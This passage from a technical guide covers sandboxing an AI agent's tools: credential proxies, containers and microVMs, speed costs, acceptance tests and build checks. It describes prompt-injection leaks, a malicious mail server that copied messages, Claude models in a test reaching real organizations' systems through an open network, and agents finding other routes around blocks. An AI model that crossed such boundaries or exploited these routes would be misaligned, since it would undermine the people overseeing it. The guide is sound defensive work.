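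Some of Docker's options weaken the protection. One setting passes the real login token into the sandbox, as does logging in from inside the sandbox with some third-party agents. Stored keys are also available to every new sandbox unless the user restricts them to one sandbox.

An experimental option replaces the placeholder wherever it appears in a request to a permitted site. If the site lets users post comments, a misled agent could write the placeholder in a comment, and the proxy would put the real secret in the published text. A proxy should insert a credential only in the part of the request where the service expects it.

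Anthropic put the login tokens for Managed Agents in a vault, and a proxy uses them on Claude's behalf. Anthropic considered relying on tokens with narrow permissions instead, but decided against it because that would mean guessing what Claude couldn't do with a limited token, and such guesses become less reliable as models improve. Narrow tokens are still worth having because they limit the damage if the proxy makes a mistake.

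The agent could also request a complete action and never handle a credential in any form. In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) describe a program that makes web requests or runs remote commands for the agent within fixed limits. They have built a prototype, but the paper gives only a plan for testing it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that inserts a secret only after it has approved the call, so a tool that bypasses the gateway has no secret to use.

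All these designs concentrate the secrets in one program, the proxy. A flaw in it could expose every credential at once, so the proxy, like the harness, needs to have few packages and a narrow interface.

### Grants for the document assistant

The table lists the final grants for the four tools. Each tool can also read its own program and packages but can't change them.

| Tool | Files | Network | Credentials |
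|---|---|---|---|
| PDF extractor | One contract, already open, read only | None | None |
| Code runner | Its workspace, writable | None | None |
| Web fetcher | None | One exchange-rate service, through the proxy | None |
| Mail sender | None | The company's mail service, through the proxy | A handle for one message |

No tool gets an environment variable that contains a secret. The harness copies the checked amounts into the code runner's workspace, so the code runner doesn't need access to the contracts folder.

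The web fetcher needs more than an allow-list, because a misled model could put contract text into the address it requests. The allow-list would let that text reach only the exchange-rate service, but the service shouldn't have it. The model should choose two currencies from a fixed list, and the harness should build the address. The proxy then accepts only addresses of that form. This lowers the control rating of the fetcher's request from 2 to 1 and its score from 4 to 2.

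The proxy now holds the mail token, so the mail sender no longer needs to. Before this change, any of the sender's ten packages could have stolen the token. Now a compromised package can only try to misuse the handle while the sender is sending a message.

The proxy also has to check the recipients. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) mentions an unofficial server for the email service Postmark that secretly copied every message to attackers. Checking the address before calling the mail sender wouldn't have helped, because the server added the extra recipient afterwards. The document assistant's proxy should read the finished message and reject it if any recipient, including a hidden one, isn't the colleague the user approved. If the proxy can't read the mail service's format, the company can restrict recipients on the mail account instead, though it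 would probably have to allow all company addresses.

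## What isolation costs in speed and lost functions

The document assistant now has four compartments, a proxy and many restrictions on its tools. These add start-up time, time on each call, memory use and engineering work, and the user may lose functions that worked before. Once a compartment is running, calls to the tool inside it usually add very little overhead. Overhead depends more on how often the developer starts a new compartment and how many they keep in memory.

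### Start-up time and call time

Bühler and colleagues measured how long five MCP servers took to start with and without AgentBound's Docker container, on a MacBook and on a Debian Linux virtual machine. They timed each server from the start command until it was ready to communicate with the agent, and averaged five runs.

| Server | Debian, no container (ms) | Debian, container (ms) | Added on Debian (ms) | Added on macOS (ms) |
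|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Maps | 76.0 | 394.6 | 318.6 | 158.2 |
| Login-key thief (test server) | 175.8 | 608.4 | 432.6 | 202.8 |
| Time | 495.0 | 675.9 | 180.9 | 160.0 |
| Weather | 620.2 | 856.6 | 236.4 | 89.4 |
| WeChat | 679.3 | 955.1 | 275.8 | 320.6 |

The container added between 89 and 433 ms to startup time. Most of that time goes to creating the container, so the relative slowdown is largest for small servers. The Google Maps server took five times as long to start on Debian, while the weather server on the Mac took only 16% longer.

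The researchers then read an environment variable, read a file, wrote a file and fetched a web page, 1,000 times each. The container added an average of 0.6 ms per operation on macOS and 0.29 ms on Debian.

The start-up times exclude the time AgentBound spends downloading and installing the server's package whenever a container starts. A real start would therefore be slower than the times in the table, unless the developer has built the image beforehand.

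### Two hundred calls to one server

Suppose an agent calls the Google Maps server 200 times on the Debian machine. Each container start adds 318.6 ms and each call adds 0.29 ms.

| Arrangement | Container starts | Added time | Later calls a compromise can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One container for all calls | 1 | 0.4 s | Up to 199 |
| New container every 20 calls | 10 | 3.2 s | Up to 19 |
| New container for each call | 200 | 64 s | 0 |

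These figures compare each arrangement with an unisolated server that starts equally often, but such a server would normally start once and keep running. Compared with that, using a new container for each call adds about 79 seconds, because the server itself also has to start 200 times.

*Caging the Agents* puts a model's response time at 500 to 3,000 ms, so 200 responses would take 100 to 600 seconds. An extra 79 seconds is a serious delay with the fastest model but a minor one with the slowest.

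Keeping one container saves more than a minute, but an attacker who takes over the server on the tenth call can tamper with the remaining 190. Restarting every 20 calls removes most of that exposure and adds about three seconds. If the document assistant's PDF extractor had to run in a container like this one, the harness could start a new container whenever the supplier changes. A hostile contract could then affect only other contracts from the same supplier.

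A lighter boundary makes the compromise unnecessary. Sandlock adds about 5 ms to a command, so 200 fresh sandboxes would add about one second. Wang and Zheng had short calls in mind, such as a 50 ms Python run, where creating a container can take several times as long as the run itself.

### gVisor and microVMs

gVisor slows down individual operations because it handles a tool's system calls in its own program. For a company's healthcare agents, *Caging the Agents* reports an extra 2 to 5 ms for each new network connection and 20 to 40% more time for reading files in sequence. Those agents spend most of their time waiting for a model, so the delay hardly matters. A tool that opens thousands of small files could suffer much more. Wang and Zheng also warn of compatibility problems with build tools.

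*Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a system that starts a Firecracker microVM for every agent job, with boot times in the low hundreds of milliseconds. Help Net Security's *Docker introduces OCI-based Kits to package agents and their guardrails* (2026) reports that Docker claims the same boot times for its hosted microVMs. Neither figure is an independent measurement, because *Tracekit Box* cites earlier work on Firecracker and Docker is selling a product.

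Starting 200 microVMs at 200 ms each would take 40 seconds, less than starting AgentBound's containers, but this compares different machines and software. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that runs both at large scale, finds that microVMs start more slowly than containers. Still, start-up time alone rarely seems a good reason to choose a container over a microVM.

### Loading the libraries

A tool isn't ready until it has loaded its libraries, which can take much longer than creating the isolation boundary. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a system that runs agents' Python code in gVisor sandboxes. They timed the loading of three large packages: pandas for data tables, PyTorch for machine learning and NLTK for text. The first three rows of the table give the range of times for loading one package at a time, and the last row is for loading all three together.

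| How the packages get into the sandbox | Time until ready |
|---|---|
| Restore a snapshot taken after loading | 0.29–0.42 s |
| Load from a shared image, compiled in advance | 1.00–2.80 s |
| Load from a shared image, not compiled | 2.74–7.28 s |
| Download a custom image, then load | 17.4 s |

Downloading and unpacking the packages took 15 of the 17.4 seconds, so narrowing a tool's dependencies makes it start faster as well as reducing its exposure. Cutting the code runner from 120 packages to 30 might save more time than switching to a lighter isolation boundary.

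### Warm pools and snapshots

*Aquifer* (2026) describes two common remedies for slow starts in cloud services that run short programs. The service can keep a compartment alive after a call and reuse it, or it can restore a new one from a snapshot taken after startup. Unlike reuse, restoring a clean snapshot doesn't carry over an earlier compromise.

A warm pool is a set of compartments that the harness starts in advance. If the harness destroys each one after a single call, every call can get a fresh compartment without making the user wait. In the Google Maps example, a pool of one might be enough, because the next container takes about 395 ms to start and the model takes at least 500 ms to produce its next request. The harness can start the container during that time, so the user waits for almost none of the 79 seconds.

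The PDF extractor needs a small change to work this way. The harness has to send the contract file to the waiting worker through a pipe when the call arrives, because the model hasn't yet chosen a contract when the worker starts.

Snapshots take up storage, and an agent's needs are hard to predict. Sivaraman and colleagues examined 6,833 agent sessions and found that 30.8% loaded new packages after the first step. Readie therefore keeps a small set of snapshots that many requests can share. For each request, it picks the one with the lowest estimated start-up time, which is

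*fixed time + (time per MB × snapshot size) + time to load missing packages*.

In the tests, restoring a snapshot took a fixed 0.32 seconds plus about 3 ms per megabyte. A larger snapshot leaves less to load afterwards but takes longer to restore. The table shows the results for 1,535 requests when every method had 15 GB of storage.

| Method | Average start-up time |
|---|---|
| Install packages for each request | 17.1 s |
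| One large shared image | 4.9 s |
| A separate snapshot for each combination of packages | 2.3 s |
| Readie's 33 shared snapshots | 0.8 s |

Separate snapshots did badly because the 1,308 snapshots took up 279 GB, so most had to be fetched from remote storage. On requests that a different agent had generated independently, Readie's average rose to 1.86 seconds. In a third test, on tasks from three agent benchmarks, Readie cut total start-up time from 1.23 hours to 0.14, but the whole run only shortened from 4.40 hours to 3.35. Those runs replayed recorded code and excluded the model's response time, so a user would notice a smaller improvement.

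Shared snapshots also undo some of the narrowing, because a request may run with packages it doesn't need already in memory. Some packages change the behavior of others as soon as they load, and Sivaraman and colleagues suggest excluding these from the snapshots. A malicious package would be worse, because it could run in every sandbox restored from that snapshot. For the document assistant, the developer should take a separate snapshot for each tool before any contract or credential enters the compartment.

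### Memory

Most agent sandboxes are idle most of the time because they are waiting for the model. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) describes the platform that DeepSeek uses to train and test its agents. About 90% of its sandboxes used, on average, no more than 5% of the processor capacity they had requested. Many sandboxes can therefore share one processor. But an idle sandbox still occupies memory, and half of DeepSeek's sandboxes lasted more than 15 minutes.

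DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one machine without trouble. The four-to-one ratio is only a rough guide to how much more of a machine's resources each microVM uses, because these are tested loads rather than limits, and the containers and microVMs do different work.

MicroVMs waste memory because the host and each microVM may keep separate copies of the same file data, and because a microVM doesn't automatically return memory it has finished with. Letting microVMs share one copy reduced DeepSeek's peak memory use by 40.2%. It also raised the peak processor load from 26.5% to 41.4%, possibly because first-time reads became slower. A separate technique finds file data that a microVM no longer uses and returns the memory to the host. On its own, it barely changed the peak but reduced total memory use over the run by 21.2%.

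*Nanvix* (2026) points out that a large warm pool of waiting virtual machines can use up a server's memory, so each server can handle fewer customers. The paper proposes an operating system that deploys a sandbox in under 30 ms, according to its developers' measurements. That speed would reduce the need for large pools. DeepSeek handles long pauses by saving a microVM's memory to a snapshot, shutting the microVM down, and restoring it when the next request arrives.

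Memory is a smaller worry for one person's document assistant, because one microVM and three light compartments should fit on an ordinary laptop. A company running the assistant for 1,000 employees would have to decide how long to keep each idle code runner in memory, because that could determine how many servers it needs.

Sharing a kernel saves memory, but a kernel crash then affects more than one tool. One of DeepSeek's agents accidentally crashed a kernel while searching every file from the root folder down, because reading a special system file triggered a bug. DeepSeek runs its containers inside virtual machines, which protects the physical machine from such a crash but not the other containers in the same virtual machine.

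### Engineering work

A process sandbox usually takes the least work because the tool stays in its existing environment. Scott Logic warns that moving a development setup into containers can range from straightforward to unfeasible. It also found that, in mid-2026, process sandboxing was much less mature on Windows than on Linux or macOS.

MicroVMs cause small problems that take time to track down. In Fedora Magazine's setup with podman and libkrun, the default memory is so small that the system may kill the agent. Files can end up with the wrong owner, and Linux's security labels can block access to the project until the developer adds the right options. An older version of libkrun stopped the Enter key from working in users' coding agents.

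Writing permission manifests by hand is fairly quick. When Bühler and colleagues did it for 24 servers, each of the two researchers took eight hours, or 20 minutes per server. At that rate, one person would need 80 minutes for the document assistant's four tools. But those manifests list only the kinds of permission, and choosing the right folders, sites and recipients would take longer.

Maintenance may be the largest burden. If four tools have separate images built on the same base, a security fix in the base means rebuilding and testing all four. DeepSeek avoids most of the rebuilding by storing the base system, the task's files and the agent's tools in separate read-only layers, which it combines when a sandbox starts. This was also faster than unpacking the files into every sandbox, and cut one test run from 79 minutes to 45. A developer with four tools doesn't need such a system, but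 should automate the rebuilding from the start.

### Functions that stop working

**Package installation** often fails first. Docker's president, Mark Cavage, argues in TechTarget's *NanoClaw AI agents find a home in Docker Sandboxes* that agents don't fit the usual container model because they immediately try to install packages, change files and start databases. He was promoting Docker's microVM product, but the Readie sessions support him on packages. The developer can install the packages an agent is likely to need in advance, or allow access to one package registry. However, agents can use a registry for more than getting code libraries. DeepSeek's agents used package mirrors to find existing solutions to problems they were supposed to solve themselves.

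Agents also often need to run **nested containers**, because many software projects start a database or test server with Docker. Giving a containerized agent control of the host's Docker would let it escape its container. A microVM can run its own Docker safely, though this may need extra setup. DeepSeek's microVMs use a layered file system that Docker's storage system couldn't run on, so DeepSeek had to give Docker a separate disk.

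**Graphics processors** are hard to share safely because the usual approach gives a container direct access to the device and its driver. DeepSeek divides some processors into hardware partitions and assigns each partition to one job. For programs that draw on a screen, it uses full virtual machines with a virtual graphics device. These virtual machines have the highest overhead of its sandboxes.

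Desktop access includes the clipboard, notifications, the camera and the screen. Containers can't give fine-grained access to these, so Bühler and colleagues suggest, but haven't built, a trusted companion program on the host that could allow or refuse each use.

**Local services** can't be reached at `localhost` when a tool moves into a container with its own network. The name normally refers to the computer a program runs on, but inside such a container it refers to the container itself. If the tool uses a database at `localhost`, the connection will fail. The developer can run the database in the same container or allow a connection to that one service. Sharing the host's whole network would also fix the error, but it would expose every other local service to the tool.

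A tool's encrypted connections can fail if it doesn't trust the certificate of the proxy that decrypts its traffic. Many programs keep their own list of trusted certificates, so adding the proxy's certificate to the operating system's list may not be enough. Turning off certificate checks removes the error, but leaving them off is dangerous if the tool later runs without the proxy.

**Shared caches** save downloaded packages and partly built programs for reuse. In *custom coding agent sandboxing with nono*, a developer describes how coding agents' built-in sandboxes kept getting in his way, partly because he stored his caches for the Go programming language in unusual folders. If several tools can write to the same cache, a compromised tool can replace a package that another tool will run. Each tool should have its own cache, or share one that only a trusted build process can change.

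### Limitations of current products

*Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026) compares nono, Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and OpenShell. The four use different isolation boundaries, so a user gives up different things with each.

Nono restricts an ordinary process with Landlock. According to Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026), it works on Windows only through the Windows Subsystem for Linux, and its limits stay in place until the process ends. A tool that later needs another folder may therefore have to restart. Nono can give each tool call its own permissions, which suits the document assistant better than one set for the whole session.

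NVIDIA's OpenShell uses Landlock and seccomp and relies on Docker. NVIDIA's *What is the best tool for sandboxing an AI coding agent* (2026) advertises a two-command setup and an option to use a graphics processor. This is marketing, and an easy setup doesn't mean the default rules suit a particular project.

Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox use microVMs, so the agent can change its environment freely. They need a processor that supports virtualization and more memory than nono's process sandbox.

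Even with these slowdowns and lost functions, isolation does not give complete protection. In *AI Insight #5*, TNG Technology Consulting tested nono, Claude Code's sandbox and two of its own products against six kinds of attack. None blocked all six, but TNG still considered each better than no sandbox.

### Fewer prompts, and the temptation to turn isolation off

Isolation can also save time. Without it, the usual protection is to ask the user before each action, and NVIDIA notes that developers must then keep returning to the application to approve them. The agent doesn't need to ask if a sandbox makes the action harmless.

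In October 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts in Claude Code by 84% in its internal use. Anthropic didn't explain which tasks or settings it had counted, so other users may see a very different reduction. The figure also doesn't measure safety, since a sandbox with loose rules would reduce prompts even more.

Errors caused by a sandbox can take up the time it saves on prompts. If it blocks ordinary work several times a day, users will look for a way around it, and the quickest is often to allow the whole home folder, open the network or switch the sandbox off. The developer who had trouble with his Go caches replaced the built-in sandboxes with nono, which was a good outcome, but someone less patient might have stopped using a sandbox altogether.

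A developer can make people less likely to allow everything by testing the sandbox on normal work before anyone depends on it. When the sandbox blocks something, the error message should name the file or site and explain how to request access to only that. A message that reads only "permission denied" encourages people to turn off all the restrictions.

### Choosing a boundary and a lifetime

Before choosing a boundary, the developer should ask whether the tool needs the operation. The document assistant's code runner has a score of 6 in the inventory and needs a microVM, but its user only wants to add up amounts and convert a currency. A fixed function in the harness could do both in a few lines of code, and replacing the code runner with it would remove the riskiest operation, 30 packages and the microVM. The developer should keep the code runner only if users actually ask for calculations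 that nobody can predict.

The table gives a reasonable starting point for common operations.

| Operation | Boundary | Lifetime | Remove it instead if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parse a stranger's file | Process sandbox without network; gVisor on a shared server | One file | The sender can supply the data in a simple format |
| Run code the model writes | MicroVM without network | One task | A few fixed functions cover the work |
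| Fetch data from a known service | Container with an enforced proxy | One call, from a warm pool | A daily download by the harness is recent enough |
| Send a message | Separate user or container, with the token in a proxy | As long as the agent runs | The user can send a draft |
| Install packages | Build container without user data or secrets | One build | The developer knows the packages in advance |
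| Compute on a graphics processor | Container with its own hardware partition | One job | An ordinary processor is fast enough |
| Operate desktop programs | Full virtual machine or separate user session | One task | The program offers a narrow interface for the same action |
| Delete production data | No boundary makes a permitted deletion safe | None | The agent's job doesn't require deletion; otherwise, a person approves each one |

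## Testing the boundary and keeping it in place

Only a test can show whether each compartment's actual capabilities match the table of grants. A firewall rule may have failed to load, or a container may have started with its default network.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models in a partner's test environment gained access to the systems of real organizations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor the partner knew. Anthropic concluded that carefully checking every internet path beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the company had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration. Anthropic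 now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation.

### Why a model's refusal proves nothing

Asking the agent to read a private file doesn't test the boundary if the model refuses, because no request reaches the boundary. The file could still be open to any code in the compartment. The model may comply if someone words the request differently, and a malicious library can try to read the file without going through the model.

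The network was open in all three of Anthropic's cases, but the models behaved differently. One stopped after identifying the system it had reached as real, while another continued. Anthropic notes that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. Still, a model stopping does not show that the network is closed.

A model's report that it tried and failed to cross the boundary is weak evidence that the boundary works, since the model may have used the wrong path. The developer should test with a script that directly makes the requests the boundary is meant to block.

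### The acceptance test

1. Put marker files in places the tools must not read. Each file contains a different random string and nothing private.
2. Set up a test address, a server that the developer controls and that records every connection and name lookup.
3. Run the test script outside the compartments, where every attempt should succeed. This shows that the marker files exist and the test server works.
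4. Have the harness start each compartment as it would for real work, and run the same script inside.
5. Confirm that every forbidden attempt fails with the expected error and appears in a log outside the compartment.
6. Run normal tasks and compare the results with those from before the isolation.

The table lists the forbidden attempts for the document assistant.

| Compartment | Read | Write | Connect | Start a program |
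|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF extractor | Marker next to the contract | The contract | Test address | A shell |
| Code runner | Marker in the user's home folder | Its own packages | Test address | Allowed |
| Web fetcher | Marker in the contracts folder | Its own packages | Test address, directly and through the proxy | A shell |
| Mail sender | Marker in the code runner's workspace | Its own packages | Test address, directly and through the proxy | A shell |

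The script must run under the same restrictions as the tool. If the PDF extractor applies its system-call filter after loading its libraries, the script should start after the filter is applied, when the parser would begin reading the contract.

On one user's computer, the mail sender would probably fail its first test, because its boundary is a separate user account and an ordinary account can start a shell. The developer would have to add a system-call filter that blocks new programs once the mail sender is running. On Linux, the filter has to cover both `execve` and `execveat`, because either can start a program.

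### Reading the errors and logs

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents under increasingly strict limits and tested the limits before each run. A blocked website returned a 403 error, a connection that tried to bypass the proxy was refused, and writing to a protected folder produced a "read-only file system" error. If an attempt fails in some other way, such as a timeout, the developer should find out why before counting the test as passed, because the test server may have been down.

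If any of these checks failed, the researchers discarded the sandbox and never started the agent. *RecreationWorld* (2026), which tests agents that rebuild existing software, also checks the boundary under the agent's user identity and discards the run if a check fails. The document assistant's harness should likewise not start a tool whose compartment fails a check.

A passing test shows only that the boundary held against the actions tested. The strictest policy in *Permission Denied* blocked writing to most of the system but did not restrict reading, so the checks used there would not show whether the PDF extractor can read other suppliers' contracts.

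Some boundaries stop an attempt without logging it. If a container doesn't include the user's home folder, the kernel reports that the marker file doesn't exist rather than denying access, so the security log may have no entry. The system-call monitor from the inventory can record the attempt instead.

Refused requests are also common in ordinary work. Under the strictest policy, Davidovich and colleagues found at least one blocked action in 675 of the 2,051 runs with complete records. Runs that hit the network limits averaged 10.5 refused connections. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence of an attack. An attempt to open a marker file is much more suspicious because no normal task needs one, so the developer should leave the markers in place after the test.

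### Checking that normal work still works

The normal test for the document assistant is the user's original request to read the contracts, add up the amounts, convert the currency and email the total. The developer can fill the folder with the same scans and files with unusual fonts that were used to test the removal of packages. The developer can also record the tool calls from a successful run and replay them without the model, so that any difference comes from the isolation.

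Davidovich and colleagues did something similar with the reference solutions to 89 programming tasks. Under the strictest policy, 50 still worked and 32 worked only after the researchers rewrote them. The other seven tasks were impossible because they required something the policy blocked, such as installing a program in a read-only folder.

| Reference solution | Agents' success without limits | With the strictest limits |
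|---|---|---|
| Still worked | 73.8% | 71.8% |
| Needed rewriting | 70.3% | 54.5% |

Replaying known solutions therefore showed in advance where agents would have trouble. It costs much less than running the agents and identifies which permission the developer needs to reconsider.

The check can also be wrong. In one task, the agents had to build the database program SQLite. All 36 attempts under the strictest policy failed the original check, which searched only the standard program folders. When the researchers made it also search the folder named in the task, 80.6% passed. If the document assistant seems to have lost a function, the developer should first see whether the result is in a new place.

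### The same effect through another route

Microsoft reports closing two gaps in Azure SRE Agent after the redesign. In the first, mentioned earlier, the agent used another route to perform a blocked action. Microsoft doesn't say which action or route. A typical case would be a harness that blocks a delete command in its cloud tool but lets the agent run a script that sends the same request.

Operating system restrictions cover what the script does while it runs, which the harness's check does not, but they apply only inside the sandbox. NVIDIA warns that some coding agents leave their file-editing and search tools outside the sandbox, along with the shell commands that start local MCP servers.

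Blocked agents look for other routes even when nobody is attacking. In *Permission Denied*, the share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7% under the strictest policy. In one task, the main sites for R packages were blocked, and agents tried other sources until they found an approved one that had the package. That route was allowed, but an agent this persistent may also find one the developer forgot to close.

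In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), the agents ran in containers that could reach only an approved model service, and the researchers had turned off web search. A search route through an "Apps" feature still worked, probably because the search ran on the provider's side of the approved connection. The researchers excluded every block of runs with a recorded attempt to use this route.

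The acceptance test should therefore start from the effect and try every route to it.

| Effect to prevent | Routes to try |
|---|---|
| Marker text leaves the machine | A connection by name, by numerical address and on an unusual port; a name lookup; the address given to the web fetcher; an email with a hidden extra recipient |
| A tool reads a file it wasn't given | The direct path; a child process; a link in the code runner's workspace that the harness might follow |
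| Code runs outside its compartment | A changed start-up file, hook or MCP start command |

If one route past the boundary works, putting the control where all the routes meet is usually better than blocking that route alone. For email, this is the proxy that adds the mail token, because a message can't leave without the token.

A script tests only the routes its author thought of, so Anthropic asks its evaluation partners to also let the model look for ways out, under close supervision and without internet access. Any way out the model finds is useful evidence, but a failed search doesn't show that none exists.

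### An approved server that changes

The second gap Microsoft closed was that an MCP server could widen its interface after approval, and the protocol could not detect the change. For example, a mail server might add an optional BCC field. Every old request would still work, so ordinary tests would pass, but a misled model could now send contracts to a stranger.

*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) describes a tool in version 0.1.34 of Desktop Commander that accepted a command and a time limit. The next version also let the agent choose which shell would run the command. A rule written for commands in one shell may not restrict them in another.

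In a study of eight MCP clients, developer kits and scanners, none of the six whose behavior could be determined prompted for new approval when a tool's inputs widened. One had an optional check that reported any change. The code editor VS Code tied approval to the tool's name, so the approval still applied after the inputs widened.

They then compared rules for asking again on 604 releases of 39 servers. Of the 580 changes that kept old calls working, 412 widened the inputs.

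| When the client asks again | Requests for approval | Widening changes accepted silently |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to the tool's definition | 2,004 | 0 |
| Any change to its inputs | 1,197 | 0 |
| A change that may widen its inputs | 645 | 0 |
| A change that breaks old calls | 617 | 412 |

The researchers devised the third rule themselves. It is probably less useful than it looks, because most of the 412 changes were likely harmless. The researchers confirmed that at least 76 affected something important, such as where data goes or how a command runs, and these came from only a few servers. The rule also ignores descriptions, where an attacker can hide instructions for the model. The document assistant has only four tools, so its developer can manage the strictest rule.

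No rule in the table detects a server that changes its behavior but not its definition. If the server runs locally, a hash of its package would reveal the new code. If it runs on someone else's computer, the developer can't check the code and has to rely on the tool's limited grants.

The public MCP registry doesn't solve the problem, because it stores no tool definitions. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the registry. About 40.6% had changed something, such as their description or destination, without changing the identifiers that a client would check. Most of these had only rewritten their descriptions. The more serious finding is that 370 servers had moved their remote address to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a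 takeover. Kraishan recommends that clients store the approved host and package hash and warn the user if either changes.

### What should trigger a new review

| Change | Main risk | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Lock file | A new or malicious package | Package count, system-call log and that tool's acceptance test |
| Tool description or inputs | Hidden instructions or a new power | Inventory row and approval |
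| Mount | Exposed secrets, or files that the host later runs | Read and write attempts |
| Network rule or remote host | A new way for data to leave | Connection attempts and name lookups |
| Base image | New programs, start-up files or default settings | The whole test |
| Kernel or sandbox software | A restriction that no longer applies | The whole test |

A new model may use the tools differently, so the normal tasks need to be run again after a model change. The tests that attempt forbidden actions don't need repeating, because changing the model doesn't change the boundary.

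Some changes, such as an administrator editing a firewall rule by hand, happen without any of these triggers. The harness should therefore run a short version of the test whenever it starts.

### Making the build fail

A build is the automated process that turns source code into a version ready to run. To make reviews hard to skip, the developer stores the approved grants in a file and has each build compare the new version with it:

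```
check_build(approved, new):
    for each tool in new:
        require tool is in approved
        old = approved[tool]
        require tool.files are within old.files
        require tool.destinations are within old.destinations
        require tool.credentials are within old.credentials
        require tool.definition_hash = old.definition_hash
        if tool.can_start_programs:
            require old.can_start_programs

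    pairs = sum of packages × permissions for each tool
    require pairs <= approved.pairs
```

"Within" means the new grants allow nothing the old ones didn't. Read-only access to a folder is within writable access to it, but not the other way round. If a `require` line fails, the build stops until someone reviews the change and updates the approved file.

The document assistant's approved package-permission count is 135. Giving the code runner network access would add one pair for each of its 30 packages, raising the count to 165, so the build would fail.

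The count can miss a dangerous change. Suppose a developer cuts the PDF extractor from 40 packages to 20 and also gives it network access. The extractor still has 40 pairs, so the total stays at 135, but a compromised parser could now send the contracts out. Comparing destinations would catch this. Neither check would catch a malicious update to an existing package, so a changed lock file still needs its own review.

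The check should use the settings the compartment actually starts with, because a configuration file may leave out defaults such as Docker's internet access.

mcp-warden, a small open-source tool, does the comparison for tool definitions. A person approves a server's current definitions, and mcp-warden saves them in a signed file with a hash. On every proposed code change, it reads the definitions from the server again and fails the build if they differ.

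A growth check like this is more useful than a fixed risk limit. Huang and colleagues suggest failing the build when mcp-sec-audit rates a server's risk as critical. But no sample in their tests was rated critical, including the deliberately vulnerable servers, so all of them would have passed.

A remote server can also change between builds, so the harness should compare tool definitions whenever it loads them. Ameur and colleagues built a proxy that hides a changed tool from the model and refuses calls to it until the change is approved. The proxy added about half a millisecond per call.

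If a coding agent maintains the document assistant and can edit both the grants and the approved file, it can approve its own changes. The developer should keep the approved file where the coding agent can't write to it and require a person to approve every edit.
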